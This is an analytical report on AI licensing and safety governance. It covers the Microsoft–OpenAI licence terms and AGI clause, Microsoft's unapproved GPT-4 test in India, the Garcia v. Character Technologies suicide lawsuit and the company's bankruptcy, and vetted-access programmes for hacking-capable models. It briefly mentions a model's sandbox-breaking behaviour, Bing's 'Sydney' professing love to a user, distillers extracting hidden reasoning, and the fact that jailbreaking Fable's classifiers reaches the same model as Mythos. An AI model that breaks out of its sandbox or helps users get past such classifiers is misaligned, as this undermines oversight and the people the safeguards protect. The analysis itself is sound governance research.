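By October 2025 OpenAI was converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it. OpenAI (2025) announced new terms under which Microsoft would keep "exclusive IP rights", and OpenAI's API would stay exclusive to Azure, until artificial general intelligence (AGI). The announcement does not define AGI, which usually means a system that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI continued to run its own products, so "exclusive" again described something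 closer to a sole licence.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and now covered models created after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when AGI arrived, whichever came first. OpenAI did not count weights or fine-tuning code as research methods, so Microsoft kept its rights to both and could adapt the models as well as run them.

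However, OpenAI placed "models intended for internal deployment or research only" in the research category, so Microsoft had rights of some kind over models that OpenAI had not released. A developer might withhold a model from the public because of its dangerous capabilities and still owe its licensee access to it. OpenAI did not explain whether Microsoft could put such a model into a product or only study it.

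Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. But if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", apparently a limit on the computation used to build them. OpenAI described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, so they would have hardly constrained Microsoft at the time.

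OpenAI gained some freedom in return. It could develop products with other companies, although any such product sold through an API had to run on Azure. It could also serve American national security customers on any cloud and publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", which suggests that the earlier agreement had restricted such releases. An exclusive licensee has a commercial reason to oppose the free release of models it paid to license, which can keep weights unpublished even when safety is not a consideration.

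### The AGI clause

Before October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. In principle this was a strong safety control, because it let OpenAI cut back Microsoft's rights just as the technology became most powerful. It also gave OpenAI bargaining power. Windows Central reported claims that OpenAI was planning to release an AI coding agent, use it to justify declaring AGI prematurely, and so free itself from Microsoft.

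The 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusivity, its rights to research methods and the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement, but Microsoft would keep its rights to the models until 2032. OpenAI therefore gave up the power to withhold its most advanced systems from Microsoft by declaring AGI. On safety, it received a promise of "appropriate" guardrails in exchange.

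### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same statement. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, though they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support what a product needs and chooses not to.

The amendment allows OpenAI to sell its hosted products through Amazon's cloud, which changes where they run and possibly whose servers hold the weights. It also makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. This goes further because it allows OpenAI to give other companies rights comparable to Microsoft's, as PPC Land explains. A company with such rights could use the models in its own products. The statement names no second licensee.

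OpenAI already had deals with two other cloud providers, Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had complained about the Amazon deal without going to court (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and the deal made Amazon's cloud the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

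OpenAI must now share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so AGI would not end the payments. Microsoft also no longer has any exclusivity that AGI could end. Foley and The Next Web conclude, mainly from the payment terms, that the AGI clause has gone, but it is less certain that all of it has. Under the 2025 terms AGI would also have ended Microsoft's rights to research methods, and the 2026 statement does not cover those rights, the expert panel or the guardrails. The Next Web adds that the old clause made Microsoft responsible for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but according to OpenAI's 2025 account, OpenAI made the declaration and the panel checked it.

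| | September 2020 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could deploy | Microsoft, in its own products; OpenAI, through its API | Microsoft; OpenAI, with its API on Azure except for US national security customers | Microsoft; OpenAI, on any cloud; any other company OpenAI chooses to license |
| Who could adapt the model | Microsoft and OpenAI; API customers, with OpenAI's tools | Microsoft, with a compute limit on using OpenAI's technology to build AGI; OpenAI | OpenAI; Microsoft's licence to the models continues, but the statement gives no details on adaptation |
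| What OpenAI kept | Its own use and its API business | Its own use, consumer hardware, some joint products, and some open-weight releases | Its own use, the choice of cloud, and the right to license others |

### What the announcements leave out

The companies announced these terms in summaries of a page or less, which omit most of what a safety regulator would want to read. They do not show:

- whether OpenAI can audit Microsoft's use of a model, suspend it, or end the licence over a safety failure
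- who decides which guardrails are "appropriate" for a model built after AGI, and what happens if Microsoft disagrees
- the size of the compute thresholds and the capability criteria for open-weight releases
- whether Microsoft may sublicense the models, and to whom
- whether Microsoft's rights include the versions that OpenAI reserves for vetted cybersecurity customers
- what Microsoft must do with its copies and fine-tuned versions after 2032
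- which company pays if a model harms someone.

The first omission matters most because, if OpenAI has a contractual power to stop Microsoft, the public cannot tell when that power applies or whether OpenAI has ever used it.

### GPT-4 in India

In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that models including GPT-4 had gone through them.

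The first signs of a problem came in February 2023, after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it loved him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed to the evidence on Microsoft's support forum. Testers there were describing similar behaviour by late November 2022, according to Futurism, and a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm that the company had been testing before the launch. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first. None of these reports established which model the Indian users had used, or whether the board had approved the test.

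Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made that allegation in June 2024, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. By his account, the board found out about this through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

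Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied Kokotajlo's account, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reasonably treated it as a single disputed complaint.

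Later evidence supports Kokotajlo on the main point. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation and reports that Microsoft had by then confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in India. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives a similar account in a book. She writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell his own board of directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval, according to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

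In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

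That testimony, Microsoft's reported confirmation and the two journalistic investigations make it very likely that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users without the board's prior approval. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not have to decide this point because the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, not Bing.

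Kokotajlo complained that the board did nothing about the wider launch, while Shaw said that reviewers approved it. These could both be true, since the board may have looked at the model late and let it through. It is unclear whether Microsoft broke a contractual duty, because the board's remit covered "first release" and "downstream deployment", and Microsoft could argue that a limited trial was neither. But people using Bing in India would not have been able to tell the trial from a release, so a licence for a dangerous model should define deployment to include any trial on the public.

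A separate episode suggests that OpenAI did not always respect its own safety reviews. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She did not believe him, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Her reported testimony does not connect this episode with India.

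The Indian test was among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. He returned within days. Microsoft, the licensee, faced no serious consequence from the test. It kept its licence and two years later obtained rights to post-AGI models.

### Does exclusivity make a model safer?

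There is a good case that an exclusive licence makes a dangerous model easier to control. A developer with one licensee has only one company to vet and one set of servers to worry about. The two can build a shared review process, which would be much harder to run with 20 competing licensees. If something goes wrong, it is clear which licensee was responsible. The licensee also has a reason to protect the weights, because a leak would destroy the value of its exclusive right.

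Some of this held true for Microsoft and OpenAI. They created a joint board, and once the Indian test came to light there was no doubt about who had run it. Exclusivity may also have kept OpenAI's weights away from other companies for several years, a benefit that is easy to overlook because it consists of accidents that did not happen.

But supervision failed during the test in India, even though OpenAI had only one licensee to watch. If Kokotajlo is right, the board learned of the test from complaints about Bing's behaviour, not from Microsoft. Knowing who the deployer was did not help much, because Microsoft had access to the model and ran its own search engine, so it could start a trial without asking. OpenAI apparently had no technical means of delaying one.

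The 2020 grant also left OpenAI in the market, so there was never just one deployer. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had a popular chatbot, ChatGPT, and Microsoft was preparing one for Bing. Each had a commercial reason to hurry. OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly with Bing, according to the report in Lokmat Times, but Microsoft launched anyway. An exclusive licence in the strict sense would have removed this rivalry, but only by taking OpenAI out of the market and leaving every deployment decision to Microsoft, which a developer that cares about safety would be unlikely to accept.

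The other objection to exclusivity is the bargaining power it gives the licensee. By 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, and OpenAI had promised to use no other cloud. Ending the licence over a safety breach could have endangered OpenAI. Microsoft seems to have used its position early on. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its competitor Anthropic, had wanted OpenAI to be bound to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. According to his notes, which Tech Brew describes based on the New Yorker's investigation, this was his main safety demand during the 2019 investment, and he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. The notes are one participant's account of the negotiation,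 but they show how a large investor could block a safety commitment that would cost it money.

Exclusivity was only one source of that power. Microsoft also owned shares in OpenAI and supplied its servers, and a non-exclusive licensee with the same shares, servers and access to the weights could have run the same test. The Indian episode is therefore stronger evidence against giving a licensee its own copy of the weights than against exclusivity. Exclusivity also made OpenAI dependent on Microsoft, because OpenAI had no other cloud provider to turn to if the two companies fell out.

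The 2026 amendment reduces that dependence, and OpenAI can now refuse Microsoft something without losing its only route to market. It may also mean more companies to supervise, including Amazon, which has its own large investment and exclusive right. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models until 2032. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to reviewing its own deployments, by monitoring its most capable models for signs of high-risk abilities and assessing them more deeply when it finds any.

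## Google and Character.AI: a licence tested in a lawsuit over harm

This case concerns a companion chatbot and the death of a teenager, not a model that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. It is relevant because a US federal court had to decide whether Google could be held responsible for harm from an app run by another company, Character.AI. Google's ties to Character.AI included shared technology, cloud computing and, later, a licence. The dispute over Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India stayed among the companies and their staff, but here the teenager's mother, who was not a party to any deal between Google and Character.AI, sued both companies.

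### The August 2024 deal

On 2 August 2024, Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI app, announced it was granting Google a non-exclusive licence to its large language model, the system that wrote the chatbots' replies. Character Technologies was the licensor, even though Google was a much larger company and had once employed the start-up's founders. Reuters' report, Cai (2024), *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, and the announcement by Google's Delaware lawyers, Potter Anderson (2024), both describe Google as the licensee.

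The deal was worth $2.7 billion, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) reports that, besides the licence, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of their researchers, and existing investors were bought out. Character Technologies kept the app and could run it on its own models or other companies', according to the blog post quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. The defendants later told the court that Google was the only licensee. This is consistent with a non-exclusive licence, which allows the licensor to license others but doesn't require it.

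Google's links to the technology began before the licence. The following history comes from the plaintiff's complaint, as set out in the court's order. Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The two engineers left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying their company with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in return for a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares.

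### What the court had to decide

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app lacked adequate protection for children and that its designers had made the chatbots seem too human.

Her son died five months before Google received the licence, so Google's use of its licensed rights cannot have contributed to his death. The case against Google rested mainly on what it had allegedly supplied to Character Technologies beforehand.

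The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could plausibly support a legal claim, without weighing evidence. In May 2025 Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and allowed the others to continue. She did not find that Google or anyone else was liable.

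The defendants had also argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

### Google as the maker of a component

Florida law makes a component manufacturer liable for harm from a finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the product and this created a defect that caused the harm.

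Google argued that Character.AI contained no proprietary Google parts and that Google had not substantially participated in any integration. Conway accepted that using technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, would not make Google a supplier. She cited a case in which a generic drug maker's use of the same label as the brand-name manufacturers did not make those manufacturers suppliers of a component of the generic drug.

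Garcia also claimed that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. The defect she alleged was the model's human-like manner. Conway cited the cloud deal as evidence that Google participated in integrating the model into the app, since Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

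The reasoning about the cloud deal is the weakest part of this ruling, because renting out the computers that run a model is different from helping to build the model into an app. Conway herself cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found that the company had not substantially participated in integrating the seats into the cars. At trial, Garcia would probably have needed evidence that Google's staff had worked on the app or its model.

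The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway held that it was a product where the claims arose from the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages. She did not extend this to claims arising from the ideas and expressions in the conversations.

### Google as a knowing helper

Someone who aids and abets another's wrongdoing can be liable for it. Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google gave substantial assistance, and that Google actually knew about the wrong rather than carelessly failing to notice it.

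To show that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, Garcia relied on internal Google reports about LaMDA's dangers and on research by Google employees into the risks of its AI models. Conway held that this evidence could support that inference. She compared it with a case in which a bank's investigator had found unusual activity in a fraudster's accounts. The comparison is imperfect because Google's reports concerned its own model. They show knowledge about Character.AI only if the two models were alike in the relevant respects.

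On assistance, Google could cite *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the US Supreme Court declined to hold social media companies responsible for a terrorist group's use of their platforms. Conway distinguished that case because those platforms were open to everyone and treated the group like any other user. Garcia alleged that Google's cloud service was available only to sophisticated customers and that Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' needs.

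Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a breach of strict product liability, since a manufacturer can be liable without knowing of the defect. Conway disagreed, reasoning that a helper may still know that a product is defective even if the law does not require its maker to know.

### The remaining claims against Google

On the negligence claim, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over an app as equivalent to custody of its user. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public". She did not analyse Google's role separately, although Garcia herself said that Google had refused to release LaMDA and that Character Technologies had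 launched the app.

The court also let three other claims proceed without analysing Google separately: failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, and violation of a Florida statute against exposing children to simulated sexual activity online.

The licence seems to have mattered only to the claim for unjust enrichment, which lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. Garcia argued that Google had gained access to models trained on users' data, presumably through the licence. Conway found this benefit too indirect to support the claim, but she let the claim continue because Garcia also alleged that Google had direct access to user data, including Sewell's. She noted that the evidence might show otherwise.

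### Google's reply and the settlement

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesman, José Castañeda, said Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025).

Google's denial that it made a component would, if true, have defeated the component claim. Its argument that it was a separate company from Character.AI was weaker, because component makers are usually separate from the companies that sell the finished product, and most people who aid wrongdoing are separate from the wrongdoer. Google's better argument was that it had declined to release its own chatbot and did not run the one that Sewell used.

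Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called the component ruling "historic" in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The ruling let him try to prove the case against Google, but a January 2026 court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not immediately available. A settlement does not establish that Google was at fault, since defendants also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

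Lawyers have since described the case as part of a wider trend. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how courts applied familiar terms such as "defect" and "design choices" first to social media and then to AI. The legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (Chambers, 2026) treats *Garcia* as an extension of the social media cases, in which courts looked at how software works and how its makers designed it. This trend helps people who sue the company behind an app, but it is not evidence that courts will accept the same claims against the company's suppliers. A trial judge's ruling in Florida also does not bind judges elsewhere.

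Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* argues that the ruling could bring the entire AI supply chain into court. That is possible, but Conway relied on Google's tailored service and its alleged actual knowledge. A cloud company that rents standard servers to thousands of customers would have a much better defence than Google had.

### When the licensor goes bankrupt

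Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

In December Character.AI announced the winning auction bids (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs, a new company, would buy the app and its AI models for cash and other consideration worth over $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for assets that included a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. Both sales still needed a judge's approval. CNA reported that private lawsuits and state investigations were continuing (*Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*).

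The company had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such terms are meant to let a buyer acquire the technology without the seller's old liabilities. People with unpaid claims would generally have to compete with other creditors for what the company has left, or pursue a solvent defendant such as a supplier. An indemnity from the bankrupt company would be of little use to that supplier.

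If the developer of a dangerous model went bankrupt, an auction could also transfer the weights to a buyer the developer would never have approved as a licensee. A judge would have to approve the sale, and regulators could object, as state attorneys general did over Character.AI's user data. But the main purpose of a bankruptcy sale is to raise money for creditors, so a buyer's ability to keep the model secure may not decide the auction.

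A licence also does little to control the knowledge in people's heads. Shazeer took his expertise from Google to Character Technologies and back, and now works at OpenAI, according to Dupré (2026), *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

### Why a contract does not bind the injured person

A contract between two companies can determine which of them pays for a claim, but it does not ordinarily remove the injured person's claim. If Character Technologies had promised Google that it alone would be responsible for the app, Google might have had a claim against Character Technologies, but Garcia could still have sued Google. The EU's Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach to defective products.

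The contract may still be useful as evidence of who supplied the model, who could inspect its use and who could switch it off. Unlike a complete outsider, a person who accepts an app's terms may also face limits on their claims or be required to arbitrate. But those terms may not be enforceable. Sewell was a minor, and his mother disaffirmed, or cancelled, any contract he had made. Conway allowed her unjust enrichment claim to proceed, although the defendants pointed to what Sewell had received in return for his subscription and data.

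### Suing the supplier of a hazardous model

In the earlier hypothetical example, a security firm's client used a developer's flaw-finding model to break into a hospital. If a court followed *Garcia*, the following facts would affect the hospital's claim against the developer.

| | Easier to sue the developer | Harder to sue the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it supplied | Its own model, adapted for the firm's product | Published research that the firm used to build its own model |
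| Its role in the product | Its engineers helped design the product | The firm did all the design work |
| What it knew | The firm was giving the model to unvetted clients | Models of this kind can sometimes help attackers |
| What it could stop | It hosted the model and could suspend the firm | It had no practical way to intervene |
| What went wrong | The product lacked a safeguard, such as vetting | A lawful answer contained information that an attacker misused |

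These rules could discourage a developer from looking for problems. A claimant could cite tests that revealed a dangerous capability as evidence that the developer knew about it, and a right to monitor or suspend customers as evidence that the developer had control. But deliberate ignorance would be a poor defence to negligence, which covers risks that a careful developer would have foreseen. The Bloomberg Government commentary advises companies to record their test results because they may need them as a defence. Records help most if the developer acted on them. If a report found a serious danger and the developer released the model unchanged, the report would mainly help the hospital's case.

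Handing over the weights, and with them control of the model, is not a reliable defence either. Conway based the defendants' duty on the release of Character.AI, and a court could treat delivering a dangerous model the same way.

The hospital would face a difficulty that Garcia did not, because its injury came through an intruder's deliberate crime, whereas her son was using the app himself. The developer would argue that the intruder caused the harm. That argument would be weaker if the developer's own tests had predicted that kind of attack, or if the developer had ignored warnings about the client.

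## Vetted access to hacking-capable models: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber

The hospital in the earlier example could more easily sue the developer if the developer knew that the security firm was giving the model to unvetted clients. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI now do much of that vetting themselves for the models they consider best at finding and exploiting software flaws. They offer these models only through hosted access, and they check who a customer is and what it plans to do before unlocking the riskiest abilities. In effect, each customer gets a non-exclusive right to use the model for limited purposes, and the developer can monitor that use and withdraw the right. The two companies can therefore stop misuse far more easily than OpenAI could when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, and they also decide which defenders get the best tools.

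### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that the company wanted to give defenders more time to strengthen their systems before such abilities spread.

According to Microsoft's listing, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), Anthropic's standard commercial terms and usage policy applied to the model on Microsoft's cloud. Partners may also have signed other agreements, but the main restriction was on who could get an account.

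On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose partners for whom a breach of their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

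Choosing partners this way makes sense when places are scarce, because a large supplier that fixes a flaw protects everyone who uses its software. But it does little for an organisation that runs its own unusual or outdated systems. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, far more than it could select individually.

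### One model, sold as Fable and as Mythos

Anthropic's solution was to sell the same model in two forms. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. On 2 June, a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards. Most people outside the company could not tell whether the safeguards were almost finished by then or Anthropic had relaxed its standard.

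Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the November versions. They differ in their safeguards. Programs called classifiers check requests to Fable. If a request looks like high-risk hacking or professional biology research, the classifiers block it and a different Anthropic model answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Mythos costs the same as Fable per word processed.

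Anthropic has changed the boundary between the two versions several times. From September, Fable could look for flaws in software but could not write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists other work that still went to the Opus models, including penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with the owner's permission. In November, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.2 had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than the previous version and that its safeguards were just as robust.

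This is a field-of-use limit enforced by software, whereas the Broad Institute would have to go to court to enforce its ban on gene drives. However, anyone who gets past the classifiers, which is called a jailbreak, reaches the same model that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. A disagreement over a jailbreak led to the US government order in June that caused Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic later reported that its own tests and those of outside firms had found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't prove that none exists.

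Companies can also use Mythos without joining a verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code, suggests repairs and tracks whether the repairs have been made. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run these scans on Mythos since August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This lets them use the model to find flaws without getting permission to use it for attacks.

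### The programme for biologists

Anthropic vets biology researchers through a separate program. In the summer, Fable passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give researchers access to Mythos, and announced in August that it had enrolled the first participants. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply.

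Approval applies to only one field. A verified security team is still subject to the biology safeguards, and participants in the life sciences programme are still subject to every safeguard outside their own field. This is a sensible way to divide access to a general-purpose model, since a hospital's security staff and its virologists do not need the model's help with each other's work.

### Who can join the cyber programme

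Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models in October 2026. The program had previously given vetted users access to the less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. Under the terms in the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
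|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
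| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for the first tier with a government identity document and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Eight months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. Anthropic relies on the tier's remaining safeguards and its own monitoring to contain applicants who lie about their intentions.

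The Red Team tier is named after security staff who act as attackers. A company's own red team must show that the company has a serious security programme and that its testers are competent, for example through professional certificates. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves every test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Small firms without any such proof can offer other evidence, including two certified testers and a recent client reference.

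Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks, organisation-controlled devices, and phishing-resistant logins. An attestation is a weaker assurance than an inspection because a careless applicant may wrongly believe that its controls work.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promised to move members of Project Glasswing into the Specialized tier without requiring a new approval for the models available at the time.

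### What approved customers may do

Even approved customers may not destroy data on a large scale, knock services offline by flooding them with traffic, cause physical damage, extort money or interfere in elections. Anthropic's general usage policy also applies to them in full.

By default, a customer may use Mythos only on its own code, products and systems. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs a second approval for each service. Anthropic will approve a managed service, in which the firm's own staff run the model and give the client a finished report or repaired code. The client may not send requests to the model or see its raw output. Firms can also apply to build certain defensive products on the model if their customers cannot direct it. Applications are not yet open for products that let customers write their own requests. Anyone who serves clients without approval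 can lose their place in the programme.

These rules stop a vetted company from deciding who else gets access, as an ordinary right to sublicense might allow. Anthropic also keeps a direct contract with customers who reach the model through another company's software. *Cyber Safeguards*, from the coding tool Cursor, tells applicants that they are agreeing to Anthropic's terms, not Cursor's.

The programme's rules contain no clause on fine-tuning, and there is little need for one while Anthropic holds the weights. Distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers, is harder to prevent. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Distillers had used this method to extract that reasoning.

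### Keeping records and withdrawing access

By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days so it can look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless, so a reviewer often needs the whole history to recognise it. By default, the cyber programme also requires that people can review the requests that automated systems flag.

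Some large customers are exempt from data retention because they already had an agreement that Anthropic would not retain their data. They may use the programme's models on that basis for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, does not yet support human review of flagged requests, so for now the only Bedrock customers who can join the programme are those with this exemption.

Anthropic plans to replace these exemptions with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring would continue, but the data would be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer's staff would do any human review by default. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it would leave a company to investigate its own employees, and a company that finds misuse may prefer not to report it.

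Anthropic can "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some suspensions are automatic. If a customer on Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of Red Team or Specialized users, all of its workspaces lose access to the programme until the customer is back within the limit.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for authorised offensive work such as penetration testing and writing exploits. The company says "thousands" of security professionals take part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch.

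On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a cybersecurity model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. OpenAI made it by further training its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on authorised security research, and says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Jailbreaking Astra therefore does not give someone the extra skill that OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Cyber, whereas jailbreaking Anthropic's Fable gives them access to the model behind Mythos.

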